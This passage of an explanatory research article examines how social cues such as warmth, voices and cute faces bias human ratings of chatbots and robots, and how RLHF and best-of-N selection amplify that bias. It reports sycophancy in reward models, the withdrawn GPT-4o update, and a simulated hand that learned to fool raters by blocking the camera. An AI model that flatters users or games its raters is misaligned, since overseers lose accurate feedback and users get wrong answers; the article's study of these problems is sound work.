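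The null result for perceived intelligence depends partly on the researchers' decision to leave out the edited voice, which 32 people had complained was unclear, weird or unpleasant. When it was included, voice did affect perceived intelligence ($p$ = 0.039), and people judged the edited voice less intelligent than the AI-generated one. A bad voice may therefore make an agent seem less capable, even if a good one doesn't make it seem more capable. In the main analysis, the effect of voice on one form of trust (how functional, helpful and reliable the assistant seemed) fell just short of statistical significance ($p$ = 0.051).

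Haresamudram and colleagues compared voices with each other, so their results do not show whether people rate a spoken answer differently from the same answer in writing. A fair test would have to match the time people spend on each version, because people can skim a long reply only when it is written.

In experiments on the appearance of virtual agents, the most human-like agent has not consistently received the best ratings. In a self-driving car, people most trusted an agent that looked part mechanical and part human, followed by one that looked fully human. In a study of banking chatbots, people found a highly intelligent chatbot with no visible form more human-like than one with a poorly designed appearance. A badly made animated face could therefore lower a chatbot's ratings.

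Otto always succeeded, and trust was high in every version, so a better voice or body had little room to raise it. Voice might matter more when an agent fails. Haresamudram and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot that could speak seemed about as trustworthy after failing as when it worked perfectly, whereas people lost trust in a robot that did not speak. In another, a smiling voice kept people trusting an agent despite evidence that it was untrustworthy.

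## How optimisation enlarges a bias in ratings

Many of the cue effects measured so far are modest, such as half a point on a seven-point scale. A modest effect on ratings can still greatly change a trained system, because training selects the highest-scoring of many possible behaviours. If warmth raises ratings a little, the highest-rated replies will tend to be much warmer than average.

A simple model shows how this works. Let $q$ be the quality of a reply or movement, $s$ the strength of a social cue in it, and $b$ the weight that raters give the cue. The observed reward is then

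$$r = q + b \cdot s$$

Here $b$ covers only credit that the cue does not deserve. Courtesy that is part of the job belongs in $q$.

### Choosing the best of 16

Suppose a chatbot writes 16 replies to a question and a program keeps the one with the highest reward. Developers use this method, called best-of-N sampling, to pick answers and to produce examples for further training. Quality and cue strength vary independently across the replies and follow bell curves centred on zero, with standard deviations of 0.3 for quality and 1 for cue strength. In this example, $b$ is 0.5.

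The cue's contribution to the reward, $b \cdot s$, therefore has a standard deviation of 0.5. Variances (squared standard deviations) of independent quantities add, so the variance of the reward is 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34, and its standard deviation is about 0.58. The highest of 16 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning reply's reward is about 1.03 above average.

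The gain divides between quality and cue in proportion to their shares of the variance:

$$\text{quality's share} = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + b^2\sigma_s^2} = \frac{0.09}{0.34} \approx 26\%$$

Here $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_s$ are the standard deviations of quality and cue strength. Of the 1.03 gain in reward, about 0.27 comes from quality and 0.76 from the cue. Choosing by quality alone would have improved quality by 0.53, so the biased choice achieves only about half the possible improvement. The gain in reward is also nearly four times the actual gain in quality.

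The raters are no more biased than before. An average reply gets no undeserved credit, but the highest-rated reply gets 0.76. Choosing from 100 replies instead of 16 raises the reward by 1.46, of which only 0.39 comes from better quality. The undeserved credit keeps growing as the number of replies increases, although the percentages stay the same.

The cue's share of the gain depends on how much the candidates differ in quality as well as on $b$. If the standard deviation of reply quality falls to 0.15, the cue accounts for 92% of the gain. A cue could therefore matter most on easy tasks, where every candidate performs about equally well. A cue that every candidate shares, such as a robot's fixed face, can't affect which one is chosen, though it can still create positive circuits.

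Quality and cue strength may also be related. If their correlation is $\rho$, selection changes quality by

$$\Delta q = 1.77 \times \frac{\sigma_q^2 + \rho\, b\, \sigma_q \sigma_s}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the reward. Quality falls when the top of the fraction is negative, which happens when $\rho$ is below $-\sigma_q/(b\sigma_s)$. In this example, that is −0.3/0.5, or −0.6.

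| Correlation between quality and cue | Change in reward | Change in quality | Change due to cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.03 | +0.27 | +0.76 |
| −0.3 | +0.88 | +0.16 | +0.72 |
| −0.6 | +0.71 | 0 | +0.71 |
| −0.8 | +0.56 | −0.17 | +0.73 |

The reward rises in every row, so a developer who watched only the reward would see an improvement even when quality was falling.

### Training with a penalty on drift

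Preference training usually changes the policy itself instead of choosing among finished replies. To stop the policy from changing too much, developers subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting policy $\pi_0$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the old ones. A larger $\lambda$ penalises this movement more. The best policy multiplies each reply's original probability by $e^{r/\lambda}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1, so replies with higher rewards become more common.

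Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived what this does to any trait $g$ of the replies. When the penalty is strict, the trait's average changes by approximately

$$\Delta g \approx \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(g, r)}{\lambda}$$

The covariance, $\mathrm{Cov}(g, r)$, measures how strongly the trait and the reward vary together under the starting policy. If both follow bell curves, as in the example, the formula is exact for any penalty. Quality then rises by $0.09/\lambda$ and the cue's contribution by $0.25/\lambda$, the same 26-to-74 split as before. When $\lambda$ is 0.33, the gains match those from choosing the best of 16.

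A stricter penalty therefore limits the damage a cue can do, but it shrinks both gains in the same proportion. If the correlation between the cue and quality is below −0.6, even a strict penalty leaves quality lower than it was at the start.

Real rewards do not follow a bell curve, and Shapira and colleagues show that, under strong optimisation, a few unusual replies with very high rewards can therefore dominate the result and even reverse its direction. Optimisation can also amplify a trait only if the starting policy sometimes produces it. Under weak optimisation, and for the same difference in reward, a model that agrees with a false claim half the time shifts about 25 times as far as one that agrees 1% of the time.

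### What reward models learn from people's choices

In preference training, the policy responds to the reward model's $b$, which may differ from the raters' $b$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, raters can favour agreeable replies in most comparisons without the reward model favouring them overall. Its overall bias depends on the average of the log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. Suppose an agreeable reply wins 55% of the time in nine kinds of comparison but only 1% of the time in a tenth. The strong rejection in the tenth outweighs the mild preference in the other nine, so the average log-odds are negative and the reward model will on average score agreement lower.

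*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models with people on five features of chatbot replies: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. A language model made each matched pair by rewriting a reply to exaggerate one feature, then rewriting that version to remove it, so both versions carried traces of rewriting. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and four reward models scored the same pairs.

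Averaged over the five features, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. The reward models therefore tended to favour features that people, on average, slightly disliked, which goes beyond exaggerating a human preference. The paper reports that the features were nearly three times as predictive of the models' choices as of people's, but this compares only the sizes of the correlations, not their opposite signs.

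The original training data may explain part of the difference. In that data, when only one of two replies contained jargon, people chose that reply 54.4% of the time. They may have liked something else about those replies, such as expertise, but a reward model can learn to give higher scores for the jargon itself. In the matched pairs, where jargon was the main difference, people liked it less.

Sycophancy, the most social of the five features, did not fit the general pattern. People chose the sycophantic version only about half the time, and the reward models chose it slightly less often. But the rewritten replies contained open flattery, such as praise for an "insightful question", and the evidence that people reward stock praise was already weak. By contrast, three commercial chatbots used as judges, a common substitute for human raters, chose the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the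 time.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the bias in the reward models. They took pairs of replies that both lacked the unwanted feature, rewrote the losing reply to add it, and trained the models to keep scoring the original winner higher. After this training, the models disagreed with the human majority in 32.5% of pairs on average across the five features, down from 39.4%. The average gap between how often models and people chose the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

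Despite the average improvement, disagreement with people rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy, the social feature, while it fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon. The models had not been overrating sycophancy, so penalising it moved them further from people's choices. A developer would need to estimate $b$ before trying to remove its effect. Agreement with people is also an imperfect target for sycophancy, since people's choices may be biased.

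### From reward to behaviour

Shapira and colleagues tested whether a biased reward model changes what a chatbot does. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the chatbot's first answer. For each question they produced 64 replies that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The replies that endorsed the mistake had a higher average score than the corrections in roughly 30–40% of cases.

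The researchers then had a chatbot write several replies to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. As the number of replies grew, the chosen reply endorsed the mistake more often on questions where the reward model had favoured endorsement, and less often on the others. Part of this result is almost guaranteed, because replies chosen by a reward model tend to have the features it scores highly. But the researchers had measured the reward gap on replies from a different model, so the test also shows that such a gap can carry over from one model's replies to another's.

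In an experiment with heart reactions, Han and colleagues showed that a commercial chatbot learned a social cue from its users. They compared three versions of the chatbot that differed in how much weight training gave to predicted hearts.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts received | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

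In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. After training with the highest weight, the chatbot used the word about four times as often. Both versions trained on hearts also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions, and one answered a greeting with "Hello! It was nice chatting with you." The extra hearts can't be due to length, which changed by no more than 2%.

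Some of the extra hearts may have been deserved, since they increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where a cheerful tone can be part of what the user wants. The premature goodbyes are harder to justify, because the chatbot could say goodbye without the satisfying conversation that usually came first. The reward model was also poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, so it did little to reward accuracy.

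### Training models to be warm

The example with correlated quality and cue raises the question of whether making a chatbot warmer also makes it less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this on five language models in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They collected real conversations with chatbots and had the replies rewritten to be warmer, with more empathy, informality and validation, while trying to keep the content the same. They trained each model to imitate the warm replies. The training set contained 1,617 conversations, according to the preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025).

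The researchers tested the original and warm models on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. The originals gave wrong answers 4% to 35% of the time, depending on the model and test. The warm models' error rates were higher by the following amounts.

| Question | Increase in errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Asked plainly, average of all four tests | 7.4 |
| Medical questions, asked plainly | 8.6 |
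| User expresses sadness | 11.9 |
| User expresses deference to the model | 5.2 |
| User states a false belief | 11 |

The abstract reports increases of 10 to 30 points, but the average of 7.4 is a better summary of what happened on plain questions.

Several checks point to warmth as the cause. When the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, accuracy stayed about the same or improved, so training on new text alone did not cause the errors. The warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.4 points to 7.0. Except for the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on a test of broad knowledge, the warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard knowledge and mathematics tests, so a developer who relied on those tests could have missed most of the problem.

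The warm and cold training replies may have differed in more than warmth. The warm style included validating language, for instance, and a model that learns to validate users may also learn to accept their mistakes. That would help explain why the errors increased most when users were sad or held a false belief.

This experiment trained the models to imitate warm replies, without any human ratings. It therefore supports the claim that pushing a model towards a social cue can reduce its accuracy, but not the claim that ratings will push a model towards that cue. The results also give no correlation to compare with the −0.6 in the example, because the experiment compared models before and after training, not many replies from one model.

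### The GPT-4o update

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is the best-known case of user ratings apparently making a chatbot more flattering. Two days after finishing the release, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

According to OpenAI, each change in the update looked beneficial on its own, including the added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data and better use of memory and more recent information. The company believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

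A small change in the balance between two signals can reverse the direction of training. Suppose the main signal takes away 0.2 for each unit of flattery and the thumbs data add 0.5. If the thumbs data make up a fraction $w$ of the total reward, the combined weight on flattery is

$$b = -0.2(1-w) + 0.5w$$

This is negative when $w$ is below about 29% and positive above it. Raising $w$ from 25% to 35% would turn training that reduces flattery into training that increases it. OpenAI has not published its actual weights, so this example shows only how such a reversal could happen.

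User ratings also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI tested the new model on a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between replies and how much they used it. These users seemed to like the model, and OpenAI's other behaviour tests also looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and sided with the users. It later called this the wrong decision.

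A test based on thumbs ratings is unlikely to catch a bias that came from training on thumbs ratings, because flattery affects both sets of ratings in the same way. In the model above, the winner of 16 would also look 1.03 better in a new round of ratings, although its quality had improved by only 0.27. Han and colleagues' reward model has the same limitation when used as a release test. Its predictions for ten earlier chatbot versions correlated at 0.95 with changes in the hearts those versions received. This is excellent evidence that the model predicts hearts, but it doesn't show whether the chatbots were accurate. Han and colleagues recommend using the model only alongside checks of helpfulness, factuality and safety.

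The timing of ratings may have mattered too. OpenAI admitted in its first statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025). A user may like a flattering reply at first and later regret following it, but a thumbs-up records only the first reaction. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that rewards become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the message also rates the reply, since people who hold a mistaken belief may favour answers that agree with it.

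### A simulated hand that seemed to grasp

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the classic robot example, from Christiano and colleagues' research on preference training. A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it. People watching the clips approved, so the policy earned reward without grasping anything.

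In the model, the cue $s$ was the appearance of a grasp from one camera angle, which the hand could produce without raising $q$. The cue was visual rather than social. It worked because people could not judge depth on a flat screen, and it did not require them to like the hand or attribute feelings to it. The researchers added thick white lines to the picture to make depth easier to see.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of cases in which AI systems found unexpected solutions, still uses the hand as its example of a system exploiting human perception. OpenAI's post gives no figures for how often the trick occurred or how many people it fooled. The case shows that a policy can learn to mislead raters without being instructed to, but it can't show how strongly people would reward a misleading smile.

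### Have physical robots learned social displays to win reward?

Robots have learned social displays from human reward, but only where the display was part of the task. No published study appears to have shown a physical robot learning to smile, glance or apologise as a substitute for doing its task well.

Researchers have often deliberately trained robots to be entertaining or supportive. *How to Shape the Humor of a Robot* (Weber, Ritschel and colleagues, 2018) describes a joke-telling robot, Reeti, that learned only from its audience's laughs and smiles. Reeti could choose among grimaces, sounds and three kinds of joke, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (Akalin and Loutfi, 2020). The survey also describes a chess companion that learned which supportive behaviours improved children's moods. In these cases, a grimace that makes people laugh or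 a kind remark that cheers up a child is good performance, so it belongs in $q$.

Other robots have jobs that a social display could interfere with. The robot in *Learning on the Job* (2022) learned from how engaged people seemed. Akalin and Loutfi describe a children's language tutor that learned from both engagement and learning gains. A tutor that learned only from engagement might become more amusing without teaching any better. Including learning gains in the reward can guard against this.

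In the field study *What you reward is what you learn* (2026), a robot beside the floor map of a shopping mall learned how to speak to visitors under different rewards. One reward counted an interaction as a success if the visitor rated their satisfaction at least 6 out of 7, and another if the conversation lasted at least two turns. The robot had 480 interactions under each reward. Neither of these rewards measures whether visitors found the shop they wanted, so a robot could in principle earn more of either by being more charming, without giving better directions.

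*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) calls it "social reward hacking" when a system uses social and psychological tactics to gain reward at the user's expense. It notes that this can happen without the system or the user intending it.

The lack of a robot example is weak evidence that robots are immune, because many experiments give the robot no social actions to choose from, or too few ratings to learn which actions raise its score. In the shape-fitting game, 70% of guides called iCub's behaviour intelligent when it looked at them, against 59% otherwise. If that difference is real, an experimenter would need roughly 290 ratings with the glance and 290 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A robot that learns from a few dozen button presses would probably miss the difference, but a chatbot that learns from a million conversations would detect one of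 that size.

An experiment could test this by letting a robot arm look up at its trainer before or after it places a toy. One group of trainers would reward the robot by pressing buttons. For another group, a sensor would set the reward from the toy's distance to the target. If the robot learned to look up more often under human reward than under sensor reward, and doing so didn't make it place the toy more accurately, it would have learned a social display that raised its reward without improving its performance. The experimenter would also have to check that the glance did not help trainers time their presses, since better timing is a real benefit.

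## Collecting ratings that separate performance from social cues

A friendly face can make people think a robot performed better than it did. It can also make them forgive a failure they noticed, or reluctant to give the low rating they think the robot deserves. An evaluator can guard against each of these problems while collecting ratings, but few safeguards work against all of them.

### Measuring the task itself

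Measuring success without asking for an opinion avoids all three problems. If an evaluator uses a ruler to measure the distance between a toy and its target, the robot's face cannot change the result. But somebody has to define success in advance, and developers often use human reward because nobody can. Even then, an evaluator can usually measure success for a sample of attempts and check whether the ratings agree with the measurements.

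*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured robots' success in 5,699 comparisons of robot-control systems. The comparisons ran in September and October 2026 at 124 sites, including homes, offices and factories. In each one, an operator set a task and two systems attempted it in turn on the same robot. The operator, who did not know which systems were being compared, recorded a preference and how far each system got. This was expensive, and the project hired up to 30 full-time operators.

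The main ranking uses success instead of the operators' preferences. It estimates each system's ability, $\theta$, and each task's difficulty, $\beta$, from

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \beta)}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a task in place of the rival system. If both systems fail, the task's estimated difficulty rises and neither system gets a win. An operator could still vote for the system that failed more gracefully. No system succeeded in more than 13% of its attempts at any type of task, so both systems must have failed in most comparisons.

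Success rates can't distinguish between systems that always fail. In a separate test, five systems controlled a humanoid robot and none completed any of the five tasks. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also counted how many steps of a task each attempt completed, and average progress ranged from 13% to 23%. Scoring specific steps also leaves less room for a rater's general impression of the robot to affect the result. In a different test, one system got a laptop at least nearly closed in 24 of 25 attempts but fully closed it in only 7. A rater who liked that robot might call most of those attempts good, but would find it harder to report that the laptop was shut when it was still open.

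### The same performance with and without the cue

Measuring the task shows how well a robot did, but not how much its face affected the ratings. For that, an evaluator needs matched pairs. The toy-placing robot could provide them as follows:

1. Film the arm making twelve attempts, with a blank screen where the face would be. Choose six that end inside the target and six that end at least ten centimetres short.
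2. Make two versions of each film by adding either a large-eyed face or a plain one to the screen. The movement is then identical in both.
3. Show each person all twelve attempts once, in random order. Half the successes and half the failures have the large-eyed face. Swap the faces for the next person, so that every attempt receives ratings with both faces but nobody sees the same movement twice.
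4. After each film, ask the person to press "good" or "bad", and then to say whether the toy landed inside the target.

Suppose these are the shares of people who press "good":

| | Plain face | Large-eyed face | Cue effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 80% | 85% | +5 |
| Failed attempts | 40% | 60% | +20 |
| Gap between success and failure | 40 points | 25 points | −15 |

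The large-eyed face raises ratings by 12.5 points on average, but it raises ratings of failures four times as much as ratings of successes. This shrinks the difference between the two, which a learning system relies on to learn, by more than a third.

Asking people where the toy landed helps explain such a result. If they are more likely to report a failed attempt as a success when the robot has large eyes, the face has changed what they think happened. If they correctly report the failure but still press "good", they are being lenient.

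Matched pairs measure a bias without removing it. They also work only for cues that an experimenter can change without affecting performance. Swapping a synthetic voice or a face on a screen is fairly easy, but a robot that pauses to look at someone also takes longer to finish its task.

The order of the films matters too, because people judge a machine against the last one they saw. In *Yesterday's Reward is Today's Punishment*, Ramesh, Liu and colleagues (2020) recruited 900 people to rate agents playing Atari games. In all three games tested, people rated a middling agent higher if they had just watched a poor player, and lower if they had just watched an expert. When the researchers repeated the Pong experiment with the score visible, people still rated the middling agent higher after a poor player than after an expert.

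A similar contrast may have affected the cute-face pilot. Eggers and colleagues report cuteness ratings separately for the first and second face that people saw. When shown first, the large-eyed face scored 3.71 out of 5 and the plain one 3.14, a difference of 0.57. When shown second, the large-eyed face scored 4.29 and the plain one 2.43, a difference of 1.86. These averages are rough because each comes from about seven people, but seeing both faces seems to exaggerate the difference between them.

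Random order stops this contrast from consistently favouring one face, but people can still compare the two or guess what the experiment is about. Showing each person only one face would avoid both problems but require a larger sample.

### How many people the design needs

The cute-face pilot gives a starting point for the calculation. For a comparison in which each person rates both faces, the effect size is the test statistic divided by the square root of the number of people:

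$$d = \frac{t}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{1.66}{\sqrt{14}} \approx 0.44$$

The number of people needed is then approximately

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} + \frac{1.96^2}{2} \approx 39.9 + 1.9 \approx 42$$

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the usual 5% threshold, and the 0.84 from 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The last term corrects for having to estimate the spread of the ratings. The way the paper reports its test implies 15 people instead of 14, and with 15 the formula gives 45. The pilot had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of this size in a two-sided test.

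A little over 40 people would be enough to detect an average cue effect, but not to compare the effects for success and failure. Suppose the effect in each row below is as large in rating points as the pilot's average effect, and the random variation is the same for successes and failures.

| What the evaluator wants to detect | People needed |
|---|---|
| The face raises ratings on average | About 40 |
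| The face raises ratings of failed attempts | About 80 |
| The face raises ratings of failures more than successes | About 160 |

The second row needs twice as many people because it uses only half the films. The third needs four times as many because it subtracts one uncertain difference from another. Showing each person more films would reduce these numbers somewhat, until people got bored.

If each person saw only one face, detecting the average effect would take about 120 people in total, judging by the spread of scores in the pilot. All these figures also assume that the pilot estimated the effect correctly, but an estimate from 14 people may be wrong. If the true effect is half as large, every sample size in the table would need to be about four times as large.

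### Hiding the cue from raters

Blinding hides a cue from raters so that it cannot influence their ratings. Researchers can cover a robot's face, replace a chatbot's voice with a transcript, or withhold the name of the company that made the system. But some cues are part of the performance being rated. For example, raters who only read a transcript cannot judge whether a robot receptionist sounded courteous.

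*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) compared seven policies for the same type of robot arm in blind tests at seven universities. A central server chose two policies at random and gave the evaluator their network addresses but not their names. The evaluator arranged some objects, wrote an instruction and ran both policies from nearly the same starting position. The evaluator then gave each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, chose a favourite and explained the choice.

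This procedure, which the paper calls double-blind, stops evaluators from favouring a policy because of its reputation or because their own laboratory built it. Using one type of arm also means that neither policy benefits from a more appealing body. But the evaluators still saw how the arm moved. In 11% of the 612 comparisons, their preference did not match their progress scores: they either preferred one of two policies with equal scores or preferred the policy with the lower score.

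Their explanations suggest why. One evaluator gave two policies the same score but preferred the one with "more decisive motions with less corrective behavior". Another preferred a policy because the other one moved sluggishly. These may be sensible judgments, since a quick robot saves time and one that needs several attempts may be less reliable. In another case, the preferred policy had put a cloth closer to the right place, which the progress scores had missed. The 11% is therefore not an estimate of bias, but it does show that blinded evaluators can still see style, so a policy trained on such votes could learn to look decisive without completing more tasks.

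Style did not overwhelm performance in these comparisons. Rankings based on the votes matched a ranking based on the progress scores from all 4,284 attempts more closely than a conventional laboratory test did. However, the evaluators gave those scores after watching the same movements, so style may have affected the scores too.

To hide the movement too, an evaluator could show raters only photographs of the table before and after each attempt. Those raters could not see whether the arm squeezed a toy too hard or nearly hit someone, so a second group would need to watch the full recordings. If the two groups ranked the policies differently, the evaluator would know that the movement had affected the ratings and could check whether the cause was a safety problem or a matter of style.

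Raters may also recognise a policy from its characteristic behaviour. An easy check is to ask them, after they rate a system, to guess which one they watched. If they guess correctly more often than chance, the blinding has partly failed.

### Who asks, what they ask and when

Having someone other than the agent ask for the rating reduces only the bias that comes from politeness. This is easy to do, but the politeness experiment and the studies that followed it had mixed results, so the benefit would probably be small, usually. It makes most sense for agents that seem to care about the answer, like the kitchen robot that asked whether it had got the job.

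When people rate a robot's manner and competence separately, they can credit its courtesy without also crediting its work, and developers can decide how much each rating should count. But a good impression of one can still raise the rating of the other, a halo effect that may have occurred when PR2's reactions raised its "smart" score.

A factual question such as "Is the toy inside the circle?" leaves less room for a halo effect than "How competent was the robot?" An evaluator might also ask the factual question first, before people have committed to a general opinion. But extra questions take time, so they don't suit live training.

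Delaying the rating helps when people cannot yet tell how well the machine did. *RLHS* (2025) tested this by showing raters a simulation of what would happen next before they judged an AI consultant's advice. Training on these judgments produced more useful advice than training on immediate ratings, and users remained highly satisfied. A delay can correct a mistaken belief about the outcome, such as the belief that a confident recommendation was a good one, but it does not stop people from rating an agent generously because they like it.

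Rating an outcome requires waiting for it or predicting it with a simulation, and an inaccurate simulation could mislead raters in a new way. *RLHS* acknowledges that a simple simulation may not capture consequences that develop over many stages. Delayed ratings also work poorly for live training like Nexi's, where a late press would have rewarded the wrong action.

Repeating the sessions over several weeks gives novelty time to fade. The evaluator should include a few of the same recordings throughout. Since the performance in these recordings is fixed, a fall in their ratings means the raters have changed. If the large-eyed robot keeps its advantage over the plain one after both have become familiar, novelty alone is unlikely to explain it. Such a study is slow, and the people who drop out may be the ones who liked the robot least, which would inflate the later ratings.

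### Training raters

An evaluator can also teach people what to look for. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. People compared two short drives. Under the partial return rule, the better drive is the one that earned more points, while under the regret rule it is the one with the better decisions, even if they have not earned points yet.

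The table shows whether people followed each rule significantly more closely than a comparison group did.

| Method | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing each drive's score under the rule | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching the rule, with practice | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching it in one game, then rating another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changing only the question | 9 | Yes | No |

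The first method is impractical for most training because calculating the scores requires already knowing the correct reward. Changing the question is the easiest method. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved people's choices slightly towards partial return. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the training in regret did not carry over to the second game because learning to calculate regret had tired people out.

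Raters who followed a rule more closely did not always produce a better reward model. Models trained on choices from people who had learned partial return performed comparatively poorly. The groups were also small, and the statistical tests compared individual choices, about 50 per person, so the tests may overstate how well the results would hold for new raters.

The vehicles had no faces or voices, so the experiment does not show whether training can keep social cues from biasing people's ratings. It does suggest that people would choose differently when asked "Which robot put the toy closer to the target?" than when asked "Which robot do you prefer?" It also suggests training people on the task they will rate.

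Raters also need to understand how the task works. *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* reports a 2026 experiment in which Shaheen, West and Zhang asked 211 people to help an elf plan a route past holes in the ground to a cookie. They told some people that the ground was stable and others that it was slippery near the holes. Everyone had the same goal, but people who believed the ground was slippery gave feedback that favoured routes farther from the holes.

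Participants gave feedback by choosing between two routes, correcting a route and placing obstacles to make the elf plan again. The influence of their beliefs about the ground did not differ significantly between these three methods. The researchers attributed an average shift of 0.46 standard deviations in feedback to those beliefs (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.65). This estimate is less secure than the finding that the instructions changed the feedback, because the researchers assigned the instructions at random but could only measure the beliefs.

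A learning system that received this feedback could wrongly conclude that people dislike short routes, when they were afraid of a danger that did not exist. Asking for corrections instead of ratings would not solve the problem, but an accurate briefing and a short comprehension test might. A social cue could cause the same kind of misunderstanding. For example, people might assume a robot with large eyes can see the target, and punish it for carelessness when its camera is pointing elsewhere.

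However, Shaheen and colleagues never showed the elf moving, so people could not correct their beliefs by watching it. Trainers who see a robot succeed or fail may learn how the task works, though the trainer in the Nexi experiments still misread what the robot was sensing.

### Checking whether raters are consistent

Showing people the same item twice is a simple way to test whether their ratings are stable. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched PRISM, a dataset of chatbot ratings, and found 683 cases where the same person had rated two nearly identical items. In 20% of these cases, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

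Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the greeting as something people have no real opinion about. People may instead be rating it by contrast, since the same greeting could deserve a different score when shown beside different alternatives.

In a second dataset, people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were. When two requests had the same meaning but different wording, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of it.

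Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, so removing the others changed the standard for harm as well as reducing noise. The paper does not establish that the remaining ratings train a better model. Inconsistent raters would also be hard to screen out in advance, because raters' demographic, political and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency.

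Repeated items are easy to add, but they cannot detect a social bias, because a rater who always gives the cuter robot an extra point is perfectly consistent. Keeping only consistent raters could even make a cue effect easier for a reward model to learn, because less random variation would obscure it.

### Warning raters about the bias

Warning raters about social cues is easy, but there is little reason to rely on it. In the 1997 flattery experiment, praise raised people's ratings of a computer even when they knew the praise was empty. However, that small experiment did not test a warning about a robot's face or a chatbot's tone.

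The Atari experiment gives a second, less direct reason for doubt. A visible score gave people better information about each agent, but the previous agent still affected their ratings. Ramesh and colleagues did not tell people about the contrast effect, so an explicit warning might have worked better than the score did.

The matched-pair design could test whether a warning reduces the bias. One group would read that cute faces can make people too generous, a second group would read nothing about bias, and both would rate the same films. Detecting the improvement would take about 80 people per group if the warning removed an average cue effect as large as the pilot's, and about 320 per group if it only halved that effect.

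The evaluator should look at successes and failures separately, because a warning can make people overcorrect. If the large-eyed face added 20 points to the rating of a failure before the warning and subtracted 10 after it, the bias would be smaller, but it would now lower the robot's rating because of its face. A warning could also make people stricter with both robots, which would lower all the ratings without changing the effect of the cue.

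## Correcting for social cues after ratings are collected

Often the ratings already exist, and nobody hid the robot's face or the chatbot's tone from the people who gave them. An evaluator can still estimate how much a cue raised the ratings and subtract that amount, but the estimate is hard to get right.

### Adding the cue to the Bradley-Terry model

The ordinary Bradley-Terry model explains each choice by the difference between two systems' scores. To correct for a cue, the evaluator measures how much of it each reply or movement contains and adds the difference to the model:

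$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[(\theta_A - \theta_B) + b(s_A - s_B)]}}$$

Here $\theta$ is a system's strength apart from the cue, $s$ is the amount of the cue, and $b$ is the weight people give it. Evaluators can't tell from votes whether a cue deserves the credit it gets, so $b$ now covers all of that credit. They find the values of $\theta$ and $b$ that best fit the choices, then rank the systems by $\theta$ alone.

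Suppose people compare matched pairs and choose the version with the cue 62% of the time. Both versions come from the same system, so the strengths cancel and

$$b = \ln\frac{0.62}{0.38} \approx 0.49$$

Suppose system A beats system B 65% of the time, and A's replies contain one more unit of the cue than B's. A win rate of 65% corresponds to a score gap of $\ln(0.65/0.35) \approx 0.62$. Subtracting the cue's 0.49 leaves 0.13, which corresponds to a win rate of about 53%, so most of A's lead came from the cue.

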